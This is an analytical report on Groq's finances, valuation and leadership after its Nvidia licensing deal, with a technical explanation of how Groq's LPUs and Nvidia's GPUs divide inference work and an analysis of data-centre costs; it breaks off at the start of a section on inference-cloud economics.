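The LPUs were probably almost all first-generation chips. Liu (2026) reported in *We Almost Didn't Do It*, a Forbes article based partly on an interview with Jonathan Ross, that the second generation was late and had not ramped up by the time of the deal. Ross's team then went straight to a third generation at Nvidia. Groq therefore owned the original technology but depended on Nvidia for the newest chips based on it.

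Groq counted 13 data centres in June 2026, but it doesn't necessarily own the buildings or all the machines in them. In Australia it agreed to pay Equinix, a company that rents out data-centre space, up to $300 million to house its LPUs. Three former employees told Forbes that Groq's partner in Saudi Arabia was Aramco Digital, the technology arm of the state oil company. They said Aramco Digital would buy the LPUs at a low price, pay for the data centre and split the revenue with Groq. If so, Aramco Digital owned the hardware there, and Groq kept mostly a share of future revenue.

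### How much revenue did Groq have?

Two unnamed sources told Forbes that Groq's revenue was close to $100 million a year around the time of the Nvidia deal. The $500 million that some articles give for 2025 was a projection. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates the projection to July 2025, and Liu describes it as a revision of an earlier target, reportedly $2 billion.

| Period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
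|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3 million | Actual, with a loss of $88 million |
| 2025, first target | $2 billion | Projection |
| 2025, target as of July | $500 million | Projection |
| Around December 2025 | About $100 million a year | Estimate from two unnamed sources |

If the sources are right, Groq missed even the reduced target by about 80%, and its revenue at the end of 2025 was only about what it had once expected for 2024. The sources may have meant revenue for the whole of 2025 or an annualized figure based on the latest months. If the figure was annualized, the 2025 total was probably lower still. Ross declined to comment on the year's revenue but told Forbes that Groq had been doing "okay" and hitting "some targets".

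The Saudi arrangement probably made Groq's sales look larger than they were. Ross said on a podcast in early 2025 that the $1.5 billion Saudi commitment was revenue, not fundraising. But a former employee told Forbes that it was the total value of the services the partners were going to build, which would likely include the data centre, the chips and the computing they would sell over an unspecified period. The $100 million estimate fits the employee's account much better, and very little of the $1.5 billion can have reached Groq as revenue by the end of 2025.

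### Selling the cloud, then funding it

After the deal, Groq seems to have first planned to sell GroqCloud. Bloomberg's *Groq Is Said to Reach Out to Potential Bidders for Cloud Unit* (2026) reported on 15 January that Groq had hired a financial adviser and was approaching AI model developers and publicly traded chip companies. The report described the unit as worth more than $1 billion. Former employees told Forbes in February that they still expected a sale.

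No sale followed, and by late May Groq was asking its existing investors for money instead. It may have received no good offers, or its owners may have decided that the business was worth keeping. Groq (2026) did not mention the attempted sale when it wrote in June that its board and lead investors had worked with management after the deal to focus the company on "a single opportunity", an inference cloud. It argued that, over time, running models will need 15 to 20 times as much computing as training them, but gave no source for that estimate.

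According to the same announcement, dated June 22, Disruptive and Infinitum led the $650 million round, joined by other investors "who elected to reinvest." *Inference chip startup Groq raises $650M to grow its cloud platform* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Infinitum as a hedge fund. Infinitum's founder, John Yetimoglu, sits on Groq's board, and Davis chairs it, so both lead investors had a say in how Groq was run.

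Groq raised the full amount it sought, but that is weak evidence of demand because Disruptive and Infinitum had promised to buy whatever other investors didn't. Groq has not said how much the two bought. The round was also small compared with shareholders' payouts from the Nvidia deal. Even if all $350 million came from those payouts, it would be a small fraction of the $13 billion that Nvidia paid at closing.

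### What was Groq worth in June?

Groq didn't disclose a valuation for the June round at the time (Jungco, 2026, *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal*). 中财网's *Groq获3.5亿融资估值35亿美元 Nvidia也参与投资* (2026) later reported that the round had "reset" Groq's valuation, but gave no figure.

The August round gives a probable upper limit. Bloomberg's figure of $3.15 billion, which EconoTimes cites, was Groq's value just before the August money and so includes the money from June. Suppose the August investors paid the same price per share as the June investors, and Groq issued no other shares in between. Its value before the June round was then:

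$3.15 billion − $650 million = $2.5 billion

Groq was probably worth no more than $2.5 billion before it raised $650 million in June, and no more than $3.15 billion after. The June valuation would have been higher only if the share price fell between June and August, which seems unlikely because the company was announcing expansion plans and the same investor led both rounds. The $650 million therefore probably bought at least a fifth of the company.

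### What kind of cloud?

In June, Groq planned to fill its existing data centres with its latest inference technology, including Nvidia's new LPX racks. *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) described the round as a bet that chips built for inference still beat GPUs. By August that description no longer fitted well, because Groq was raising money for clusters of Nvidia machines that would be used for training as well as inference.

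Groq changed how it described itself over the same two months. In the standard company description at the end of its June announcement, it said it had pioneered the LPU. In August it called itself "a leading global AI infrastructure platform", and the LPU appeared only in a quotation from Davis.

Groq was interested in running Nvidia chips before the licensing deal, however. Late in 2025, Ross went to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoping to buy about 100,000 Blackwell chips, an order that Liu says was likely worth billions of dollars. Huang called back three days later and proposed what became the licensing deal. The purchase would have made Groq a large operator of Nvidia hardware while Ross was still in charge. Losing its chip designers made the shift to Nvidia hardware much harder to avoid.

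The extent of the change is less clear. 中财网's *Groq获3.5亿美元融资转型AI云服务 估值35亿* (2026) says that Groq now mainly operates Nvidia GPU systems. In its own announcements, Groq describes Nvidia clusters only as something the new money will support, and it still advertises its team's experience with LPUs. 中财网 was probably describing Groq's direction rather than what most of its data centres contained in August. 金融界 reported in November that Groq was concentrating on inference for cybersecurity, a market that neither the June nor the August announcement mentions.

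### Who has run Groq since the deal?

Groq changed chief executives twice between December 2025 and June 2026:

| Date | Chief executive |
|---|---|
| Until 24 December 2025 | Jonathan Ross |
| From 24 December 2025 | Simon Edwards |
| By late May 2026 | Adam Winter, as interim chief executive |
| By 22 June 2026 | Adam Winter |

Edwards took over after only three months at the company. Groq (2025) announced him as chief financial officer on 22 September. He had held the same job at the software company ServiceMax when another company bought it in 2023, which was useful experience for a business looking for a buyer. Groq's June announcement doesn't mention him.

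Noqta (2026) described Winter as interim chief executive in its account of the May fundraising plan. The June announcement omits "interim" and calls Winter and the finance chief, Matt Eng, "long-standing leaders", although Winter joined only in 2024, to run Groq's international business.

Some press reports named co-founder Doug Wightman as chief executive after the deal, but that is almost certainly a mistake. Groq's *From silicon to cloud*, which presents the company's current management, lists Winter as chief executive and does not list Wightman. The confusion may come from a TechCrunch report, cited by Jungco, that Wightman stayed with Groq after the Nvidia deal. It is doubtful that he still worked there, since Electronic Design had reported in 2021 that he was gone, but he did remain a large shareholder, with a stake that Forbes estimated to be similar to Ross's. He was also Groq's first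 chief executive, so a new article could easily have repeated an old description of him.

Davis's title changed from chairman in June to executive chairman in August, which normally means a larger part in running the company. Most of the other senior appointments suit a cloud business:

- Alan Rice, chief operating officer, worked on data centres at Meta and was previously at xAI.
- Sinclair Schuller, chief technology officer from July, founded the cloud software company Apprenda.
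- Rakesh Malhotra, chief product officer from July, spent about ten years at Microsoft, where he led work on cloud and data-centre products.

Several of Groq's leaders helped build its cloud, but none of the eight profiles on its management page mentions designing chips. The page says the leaders took the LPU "from silicon to a global production cloud".

### What did the $3.5 billion cover?

The $3.5 billion includes the $1 billion that Groq raised in June and August. The other $2.5 billion is the value investors put on the cloud service, the older hardware, the technology, the staff and the company's prospects. Groq may have spent some of the June money by August, but any equipment it bought would count toward the company's value. The figure probably excludes the last payment from Nvidia, likely $1 billion, because the plan reported in May set the remaining cash aside for the old shareholders.

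Neither Groq nor Disruptive appears to have explained how they arrived at the price. Past revenue alone doesn't justify it. If Groq was still taking in about $100 million a year, $2.5 billion was 25 times its annual revenue, for a company not known to be profitable. Investors must have been paying mainly for growth, and Groq was planning to nearly quadruple its data-centre capacity by the end of 2027.

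They were also paying much more than the figure reported in January, when Groq was offering GroqCloud for sale. That figure was "more than $1 billion", so a valuation of $2.5 billion is up to two and a half times as high. The business may have become more valuable since January, as it had new managers and access to Nvidia's new LPX racks. But neither number is a price an independent buyer had agreed to pay. The January figure came from people who knew about the attempt to sell, and the August valuation came from a round led by Groq's own executive chairman.

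### Did Groq lose half its value?

Asia Business Daily's *Valuation Drops from $6.9 Billion to $3.5 Billion* (2026) was one of several reports to say that Groq was worth about half of its 2025 peak. As arithmetic this is right, since $3.5 billion is 51% of $6.9 billion and both figures are post-money. But Groq was a different company by August, and the much larger December figure measured something else again:

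| | September 2025 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | $6.9 billion | About $20 billion | $3.5 billion |
| What it was for | The whole company | A licence and most of the staff | The company that remained |
| Chip designers | Nearly all at Groq | Moving to Nvidia | Mostly gone |
| LPU technology | Only Groq had it | Nvidia got a licence | Groq owned it, Nvidia could use it |
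| GroqCloud | Included | Not part of the deal | Included |
| Recently raised money | $750 million | None | $1 billion |

The $20 billion figure from December was the reported price of Nvidia's deal for the licence and the team, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures. By May 2026 Reuters was using a lower figure of $17 billion, as The Star shows. Groq no longer had that team to sell in August, so it would be wrong to say that the company fell from $20 billion to $3.5 billion.

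The fall in Groq's valuation from $6.9 billion resembles the effect of a very large dividend. When a company pays a dividend, its shares become less valuable because the money is no longer in the company, but the shareholders haven't lost anything, since they now have the cash.

Forbes's estimate for Ross gives an idea of how much shareholders received. Liu puts his cash from the deal at $950 million after taxes, for an estimated stake of 9%. If every shareholder did as well in proportion, they would together receive:

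$950 million ÷ 9% = about $10.6 billion

That is 50% more than the whole company was valued at in September 2025, even after both Groq and its shareholders have paid tax. Someone who invested $10 million that September would have about $15 million in cash after tax, little over a year later. The $20 billion valuation implies a much higher figure, $29 million before personal tax. The lawsuit over the payouts could show that some shareholders got less than their proportional share, but the division would have to be very uneven for the September investors as a group to have lost money.

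中财网 reported that Groq rejects the idea that its value fell, and believes the new valuation reflects its new position after the licensing deal and the founder's departure. Groq's August announcement contains no such statement, and four hours before that report, 中财网 had written in another article that the valuation had nearly halved. The payouts support Groq's view as far as its old shareholders are concerned.

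Excluding the new money, investors valued Groq at $6.15 billion in September 2025 and the business it still runs at about $2.5 billion in August 2026, a fall of 59%. By then Groq had lost its chip team and was no longer the only company with its technology. It could previously tell investors that it had chips nobody else could get, but as Deutscher pointed out in June, other cloud companies can in theory buy Nvidia's LPX racks and offer the same kind of service.

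Even without the Nvidia deal, Groq might have struggled to keep its $6.9 billion valuation. That was about 14 times the $500 million in revenue projected for 2025, but about 69 times the roughly $100 million in revenue that Groq reportedly had. Investors who saw the shortfall might well have insisted on a lower valuation in the next round, so part of the drop to $3.5 billion may be unrelated to what Nvidia took.

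## How do Groq's chips produce text quickly, and how does Nvidia pair them with GPUs?

To write each token, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed limits how fast one user gets an answer. Groq's LPU uses very fast memory on the chip, but little of it fits there, so a model that fits on one GPU can need more than a hundred LPUs. Nvidia therefore sells the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs, as an addition to its GPU racks, and each kind of chip does the part of the calculation that suits it.

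### Prefill and decode

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and text passes through them in order. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part determines which earlier tokens matter at this point in the text. The feed-forward part processes the result and, as Deutscher explains, holds much of the knowledge the model acquired in training.

The machine answers a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it runs all the tokens of the prompt through the layers together. It saves some intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache so that attention can reuse them later instead of recomputing them. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and adds each token's results to the cache.

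Prefill does far more arithmetic than decode for each weight it fetches from memory. With a 2,000-token prompt, the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to all 2,000 tokens. When it decodes for a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight before it needs the next. Chips can do arithmetic much faster than their memory can supply numbers, so the arithmetic circuits are idle for most of decode. Counterpoint Research makes the same point about GPUs.

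### How fast can one user's answer be?

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory in a second. It gives an upper bound on decode speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Take a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. The machine has to read 70 gigabytes for every token. Nvidia's current GPU, Rubin, comes in a rack of 72 called the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia gives the rack's bandwidth as 1.6 petabytes a second, or about 22 terabytes for each GPU. The limit for one GPU is therefore:

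22,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = about 314 tokens a second

The LPU in Nvidia's new racks reads its memory at 150 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's product page:

150,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = about 2,140 tokens a second

The LPU's limit is almost seven times as high, but this model doesn't fit on one LPU, so the operator has to divide it among many. The figure of 2,140 is based on the assumption that the chips take turns. Each chip does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next, so only one is reading at any moment.

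Chips can also split each layer between them and read their parts at the same time, which is called tensor parallelism. Their bandwidths then add up, raising the limit to 300,000 tokens a second for 140 LPUs and about 23,000 for a full rack of 72 GPUs. No real system comes close to either number, because the chips have to combine their results before they can start the next step. That exchange takes up a larger share of the time as more chips split the work.

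Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which the feed-forward part consists of many separate blocks and each token goes through only a few of them, so the machine reads much less than the whole model to generate each token. Long conversations increase the amount it reads, because attention also has to read the KV cache. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 160 kilobytes for each token of the conversation, at one byte per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore adds 16 gigabytes to every step, which cuts the GPU's limit from 314 tokens a second to about 255.

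### What did Groq do differently?

A GPU keeps a model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Groq used static random-access memory (SRAM), which engineers can build into the processor next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Other chips also have SRAM, but mostly for small temporary stores. SRAM needs about six transistors per bit, so it takes up a lot of expensive silicon.

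*Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of Groq's first chip. It gives the bandwidth of the chip's 230 megabytes of memory as about 55 terabytes a second, assuming a clock speed slightly above normal.

The chip's timing is also unusual. Most processors work out many small details while a program is running. A cache keeps copies of data that the program may soon need again, and an arbiter determines which of two requests goes first when both need the same circuit. These devices save time on average, but they make it impossible to predict exactly how long a given step will take. Groq left them out. Instead, its compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip, schedules in advance what every circuit will do on every clock cycle.

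Abts and colleagues compare Groq's chip to an assembly line. The memory and the arithmetic units stay in fixed columns, and data moves past them on streams, which work like conveyor belts. To add two lists of numbers, an ordinary processor loads a few from each list into temporary storage, adds them, writes back the result and repeats. On Groq's chip, two blocks of memory put the lists onto streams so that matching numbers reach the adding unit together, and another stream carries the sums back to memory. If one list would arrive early, the compiler adds an instruction to wait for an exact number of clock ticks. Because the compiler does the planning, the circuits that control instructions take up less than 3% of the chip.

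In that paper's main test, the chip ran ResNet50, an image model small enough to fit on a single chip, and classified 20,400 pictures a second, one at a time. The team reported that this was four times the speed of other modern GPUs and accelerators. The test showed that Groq's design handled requests one by one well, which GPUs do not, but it didn't show that Groq could run a model hundreds of times larger.

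That required a network, and *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes one that connects the chips directly to one another, so that each chip both calculates and passes on data for its neighbours. Every chip adds its 230 megabytes of SRAM to a shared pool. The compiler schedules the traffic between chips as well as the work inside them, and the chips compare clocks every 256 ticks to stay synchronised. The largest system in the design has 10,440 chips and more than two terabytes of SRAM, and data can cross it in less than three microseconds.

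At 55 terabytes a second, first-generation chips that take turns could produce at most about 790 tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model. Artificial Analysis measured 284 tokens a second on the larger Llama 3 model in April 2024, about a third of that limit. The gap isn't surprising, since the limit ignores arithmetic, the KV cache and the time data takes to travel between chips. Groq may also have used two bytes for some of the weights, which would lower the limit.

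### Why does one model need so many chips?

The Groq 3 LPU has 500 megabytes of memory, about twice as much as the first chip, while a Rubin GPU has about 288 gigabytes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the minimum is:

70 GB ÷ 0.5 GB = 140 LPUs

| | First Groq chip | Groq 3 LPU | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230 MB, on the chip | 500 MB, on the chip | 288 GB, beside the chip |
| Memory bandwidth | About 55 TB per second | 150 TB per second | About 22 TB per second |
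| Chips needed to hold 70 GB | 304 | 140 | 1 |

These are minimums for the weights alone. The KV cache for a 100,000-token conversation with a model like Llama 3 70B would fill another 33 Groq 3 LPUs. An LPX rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, so with 70 gigabytes of weights loaded, it would have space for three such conversations. A single Rubin GPU could hold the same weights and 13 conversations.

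Nvidia says the rack also has 12 terabytes of DDR5, the ordinary memory found in servers. It is useful for storing models and data that the LPUs aren't using, but it's much too slow to supply weights for every token.

### Why doesn't the fastest system produce the most text?

A company that sells inference can process many customers' requests together in a batch. The chip then reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. This makes decode a little more like prefill, because the chip does more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

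Each user still has a separate KV cache, however, and the chip has to read all of them. This is how the limits work out for one Rubin GPU running the 70-billion-parameter model, if every user has a 100,000-token conversation:

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Most tokens per second for each user | Most tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 GB | 255 | 255 |
| 4 | 136 GB | 162 | 649 |
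| 13 | 283 GB | 78 | 1,010 |

With 13 users, the GPU produces four times as much text as it does with one, but each user waits more than three times as long for an answer. The company chooses how to balance total output against waiting time. Someone processing a large batch of documents overnight won't notice a longer wait, but it will be obvious to a programmer watching an AI agent work through a task.

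An agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps, and it often has to finish writing one step before it can start the next. Nvidia gives the example of an agent that writes 5,000 tokens, which takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second and about 1.5 seconds at the speed of the new LPX racks.

LPUs produce text quickly for a single user but have low total output per chip, partly because their small memory limits how many conversations they can keep going. They also do less arithmetic. Nvidia rates an LPX rack at 315 petaflops (315 million billion operations a second) and the 72-GPU rack at up to 3,600. This comparison overstates the GPUs' advantage, because their figure is for four-bit numbers and the LPUs' is for eight-bit numbers, but the difference is still large.

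At the chip design conference Hot Chips in August 2026, Nvidia presented curves showing that total output per watt falls as LPUs take over more of the work, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). In return, the speed for each user rises by up to five times. GPUs alone remain the better choice for customers who want the most tokens and don't mind delays.

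### How does Nvidia divide the work?

Nvidia described the Groq 3 LPX in a March 2026 technical post as 32 trays of eight LPUs, with direct links between the chips and a total bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second. The LPX has 25 times the bandwidth of the GPU rack but less than a hundredth of the memory.

The licensing deal included none of Groq's products, so ServeTheHome seems to have misunderstood it when it reported from the conference that Nvidia buys the LPUs from Groq. The name is also under licence, as Nvidia (2026) noted at the end of its August press release, and this may have added to the confusion.

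Nvidia's most ambitious arrangement splits every layer of the model between the two kinds of chip. It calls this attention–FFN disaggregation, FFN being short for feed-forward network. A request goes through these steps:

1. The GPUs process the prompt and build the KV cache.
2. For the next token, the GPUs do the attention calculation of the first layer, reading the cache from their large memory.
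3. They send the result, a fairly short list of numbers, to the LPUs.
4. The LPUs do the feed-forward calculation with weights from their SRAM and send the answer back.
5. The chips repeat steps 2 to 4 for every remaining layer, which completes one token.

The KV cache is different for every user and grows with the conversation, so it should be stored where there's plenty of memory. The feed-forward weights are the same for everyone, and the feed-forward calculation needs nothing from earlier in the conversation except the output of the attention step just before it. *Nvidia Inference* (2026), a technical commentary, explains the split this way. The split also means that the LPUs no longer have to store any user's KV cache.

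In the largest models, nearly all the weights are in the feed-forward part. The Cryptonomist (2026) puts it at 669 billion of 685 billion parameters in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, and writes that weights like these can fit in SRAM "at rack scale". But at one byte per parameter, they would take six LPX racks, or more than 1,300 chips, and even at four bits they would take three racks. Nvidia aims the LPX at models with a trillion parameters or more, so a customer who wants this arrangement for the biggest models has to buy LPUs by the thousand.

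The chips also have to exchange data very quickly. In an example from The Cryptonomist, a model with 40 layers needs 40 round trips between GPU and LPU for every token. At 400 tokens a second, a speed Nvidia uses in its projections, that is 16,000 round trips a second. Each one, including the calculations at both ends, has to take less than 63 microseconds.

Nvidia divides users into small groups so that neither the GPUs nor the LPUs sit idle while the other works. The GPUs can do attention for one group while the LPUs do the feed-forward step for another, and then they swap groups. LPUs follow a fixed timetable and GPUs don't, so Nvidia put a reprogrammable chip between them to take in data that arrives at unpredictable times, according to ServeTheHome. Software called Dynamo decides which chips handle each part of a request.

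Nvidia also describes a simpler option than splitting every layer between the GPUs and LPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and pass the finished KV cache to the LPUs, which then write the whole answer. This needs far fewer exchanges between the racks, but it suits smaller models because both the weights and the conversations have to fit in the LPUs' memory.

A third option is speculative decoding, which uses two models. A small, fast one guesses the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all together, much as it would process a prompt. Suppose the small model proposes five tokens, and the large model accepts the first three, replaces the fourth with its own choice and discards the fifth. The large model has then produced four tokens by reading its weights once instead of four times. Nvidia plans to run the small model on LPUs and the large one on GPUs. Only the proposed tokens and the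 corrections have to cross between the racks, and the LPUs have to store only the small model, however big the large one is.

The LPX is optional. ServeTheHome reported earlier that Nvidia doesn't prescribe how many LPX racks to buy for each GPU rack. A cloud company can start with GPUs and add LPUs if enough of its customers will pay for speed.

### How fast is it in tests?

The best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, the firm that measured Groq's older chips in 2024. In August 2026 it tested an LPX system with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. Nvidia published those results together with a measurement of its own, and ServeTheHome reported a further figure from the Hot Chips talk:

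| Tokens per second | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,431 (median) | One user, 100,000-token prompt | Artificial Analysis |
| 3,382 (median) | One user, 10,000-token prompt | Artificial Analysis |
| 4,767 (median) | One user, coding questions | Nvidia |
| 11,000 | All users of one rack together | Nvidia |

Cerebras, which also makes inference chips with large on-chip memory, had the next fastest service in the 100,000-token test. It reached 882 tokens a second, according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026). Nvidia's result was 3.9 times as high, so its advertised fourfold lead is a fair rounding.

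But the results weren't measured under the same conditions. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Artificial Analysis tested Nvidia's system on 21 August through a private, pre-release service, whereas the competitors' results came from services open to paying customers. Nvidia ran the system in its own data centre, presumably with little other traffic. A public service shares its machines among many users, which tends to slow each of them down. Artificial Analysis is independent of Nvidia, so there's no good reason to doubt the number. It shows what the hardware can do for one user, but customers of a busy cloud service may well get slower speeds.

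The speed was almost the same at both prompt lengths, which is impressive because a tenfold increase in the KV cache would normally slow decode noticeably on a GPU. However, the measurements leave out the wait before the first token, which can be an important part of the total time for a 100,000-token prompt.

At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes about 291 microseconds. An LPU can read its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds, so if the chips share each layer, as Nvidia says they do, reading the weights takes only about a hundredth of the time per token. Most of the rest is probably spent passing results between chips and waiting for them. This fits the explanation from Nvidia's engineers, who emphasise the fixed delay at the start of every transfer, when ordinary systems have to choose a link and settle conflicts over it. The LPX compiler does both before the program starts. Groq's decision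 to plan everything in advance may therefore matter as much to the speed as its fast memory.

Nvidia's coding figure is harder to interpret. Half the answers came at 4,767 tokens a second or more, and a fifth at over 5,520. Chips that run on a fixed timetable should take about the same time for every token, so such a wide spread suggests speculative decoding, which goes faster when the text is easy to guess, as computer code often is. This is only an inference, because Nvidia doesn't mention using speculative decoding in either test.

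The trade-off is low total output. The 11,000 tokens a second from a whole rack would serve only about three users at the tested speed. By the bandwidth formula, one Rubin GPU could read Gemma's 31 gigabytes of weights about 700 times a second, so with 16 users in short conversations it could in theory produce as much text as the rack's 256 LPUs. Real GPUs fall short of that limit, and the 11,000 figure may be for much longer conversations. Even so, the LPX would have to earn far more per token than a GPU to be worth its space in a data centre.

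Nvidia claims that GPUs and LPX racks together produce up to 35 times more tokens per megawatt on very large models than the GB200 NVL72, an older GPU rack. Some of that gain comes from newer GPUs. According to Nvidia's March post, the figure applies to a model with two trillion parameters at 400 tokens a second for each user. In the same post, Nvidia projected that the new GPU racks alone would bring in five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt, and that adding LPX racks would double that to ten times. The product page labels the 35-fold figure a projection, and Artificial Analysis did not test a comparable setup. It tested Gemma 4, which is small enough for one LPX rack, so its published results don't show how well GPUs and LPUs work together on a model that needs many racks.

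Jon Peddie Research, a chip analysis firm, wrote in September that the larger test would be how the system performs in production, including what it costs to run, which models it supports and how much of the time customers use it.

### When will Groq have it?

Nvidia announced on 24 August that the LPX was in full production. Nebius is the first cloud company to adopt it, and Groq plans to be among the earliest after that. Groq said the same day that it would install LPX racks and Vera Rubin GPUs with help from the computer maker Dell.

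Deutscher had written a week earlier that Groq was already running GroqCloud on LPX racks. Groq's own statement contradicts this, because Groq wrote of a future time "when Groq brings NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX capacity online". GroqCloud's customers were therefore still using older hardware in late August, and Nebius was due to get Nvidia's version of Groq's chip before Groq did.

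## What can $1 billion build, and can an inference cloud of this size make money?

Groq wants to grow from 54 megawatts of capacity to more than 200 in 2027. At 2026 prices, the $1 billion it raised in June and August would buy AI hardware for a little over a quarter of that growth, so most of the money for the expansion will have to come from lenders, suppliers, partners or another sale of shares. At typical costs, a 200-megawatt cloud would need about $1.7 billion in annual revenue to break even. Groq's annual revenue was reportedly about $100 million around the end of 2025.

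### What does a megawatt cost?

Data-centre companies measure size in megawatts because power and cooling limit how many chips a building can hold. Groq has 54 megawatts across 13 sites, an average of about four megawatts each, which is small for the industry. In June, Groq expected to approach 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. In August, it gave a slightly firmer target of "200+ megawatts in 2027".

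Adding 146 megawatts with $1 billion leaves this much for each:

$1 billion ÷ 146 = about $6.8 million

The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) estimates that a data center building costs an average of $11.3 million per megawatt, excluding land and computers. AI hardware, which tenants normally pay for, can add $25 million per megawatt. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives higher building costs for the most demanding projects, and CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports a wide range for the US and Canada. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the broker Bernstein's late-2025 estimate for building and hardware combined.

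| What the money buys | Cost per megawatt | Cost of 146 megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, world average | $11.3 million | $1.6 billion | JLL |
| Building, most demanding projects | $14–16 million | $2.0–2.3 billion | CBRE |
| Building, US and Canada | $8.9–23.3 million | $1.3–3.4 billion | CRE Daily |
| AI hardware | Up to $25 million | Up to $3.7 billion | JLL |
| Both | About $35 million | $5.1 billion | Bernstein |
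| Both | $50–60 million | $7.3–8.8 billion | Nvidia |

Groq's $6.8 million isn't enough for either the building or the hardware. If Groq rents all its buildings and spends the whole $1 billion on hardware at $25 million per megawatt, it can equip 40 megawatts.

Bernstein based its estimate on Nvidia's GB200 racks, at $3.4 million each for hardware and $2.5 million for the building around them. That implies hardware at about $20 million per megawatt, so $1 billion would equip 50 megawatts. But Groq plans to buy Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia's much higher figure already allowed for future GPU generations. If so, Nvidia's figure may be closer to what Groq will pay.

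Some cloud companies save money by installing less backup power. According to Analysys Mason's *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, a GPU cluster may lose only seconds or minutes of work in a power failure, depending partly on how often it saves its progress. Reducing backup power makes most sense for training. When an inference service loses power, its customers stop getting answers unless the operator can send their requests to another site. Groq has 13 sites, so it could probably reroute requests for some customers, but it would need spare machines at the other sites.

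### Where could the rest of the money come from?

Groq could avoid paying for buildings by renting space, as it already does in Australia. It said in June that the new money would help equip its "existing footprint", which suggests that it has unused space at some sites. According to JLL, rent in the Americas averaged $158 per kilowatt a month in 2025 for spaces of 1 to 20 megawatts. At that price, 146 megawatts would cost about $277 million a year, and electricity would normally be extra.

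Finding the space may be harder than paying for it. Only about 1% of data-centre space in the Americas is vacant, according to JLL, and a new 50-megawatt data centre takes 18 months to build on average. More than half of projects were at least three months late in 2025. Some landlords rent only to the largest technology companies because they worry about how weaker tenants would fare in a slowdown, according to CBRE. The 2027 target is therefore realistic only if Groq already has rights to much of the power it needs, and it hasn't disclosed whether it does.

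Data centre delays can reduce even a large cloud company's sales. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, lowered its 2025 sales forecast because an outside developer was late with a data centre, as Catenaa's *CoreWeave Shares Fall On Lowered Annual Revenue Forecast* (2025) reported.

Cloud companies can pay for hardware by borrowing against contracts with their customers. In November 2026, CoreWeave was seeking a $4.3 billion loan tied to its contract with Meta, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). That loan would be larger than Groq's August valuation. Lenders can accept such a loan because they expect Meta's payments to cover the debt. Groq has not announced a comparable contract, and developers who pay by the token can leave at any time, so lenders would probably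 offer Groq less money or charge it more interest.

If Groq put its $1 billion towards $3.7 billion of hardware and borrowed the other $2.7 billion at an illustrative 7%, the interest alone would be about $190 million a year, nearly twice its reported revenue.

A supplier could also let Groq pay over time, or lease it the machines. Dell is supplying the LPX racks, but Groq gave no payment terms when it announced this in August. Groq doesn't appear to have announced any loan, equipment lease or supplier credit since the June round. The Series B that Alex Davis has been pitching would be another source of money, without interest payments.

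### What happened to Saudi Arabia's $1.5 billion?

The Saudi commitment was larger than both 2026 rounds combined, but Groq can't count on it to pay for the expansion. In February 2025 Groq expected to receive the money within the year and already had the US export licences it needed, according to The Star's *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025).

A few months later, Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders*, citing The Information, reported that Groq wanted to raise $300 million to $500 million to carry out the Saudi work and expected about $500 million in 2025 revenue from its Saudi business. That was as much as its whole revenue target for the year. If its Saudi partner paid only as Groq delivered equipment or services, Groq would have had to pay for the chips first, which would explain why it was short of cash despite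 a $1.5 billion commitment.

The Saudi business then fell behind. Groq cut its revenue projections because the region didn't have enough data-centre capacity, according to Circuit's *Gulf-backed AI firms face hurdles despite billions in funding*, which also relied on The Information. The shortage probably explains much of the gap between the $500 million target and the roughly $100 million Groq reportedly earned.

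Saudi Arabia has meanwhile found other suppliers. Groq became an official inference provider for Humain, a new Saudi AI company, in May 2025. By November, Humain had a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts and a separate deal with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts, Fortune (2025) reported. *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center* (Ismail, 2026) reported that the company was installing its first 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators in February 2026. The Qualcomm accelerators are inference chips, so they compete directly with Groq's.

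Groq still lists the Middle East among its regions, but neither of its 2026 funding announcements mentions Saudi Arabia's $1.5 billion commitment. There is no public sign that Saudi Arabia cancelled the commitment or that Groq received most of the money.

### How does an inference cloud make money?

A company that sells tokens earns this much from each megawatt:

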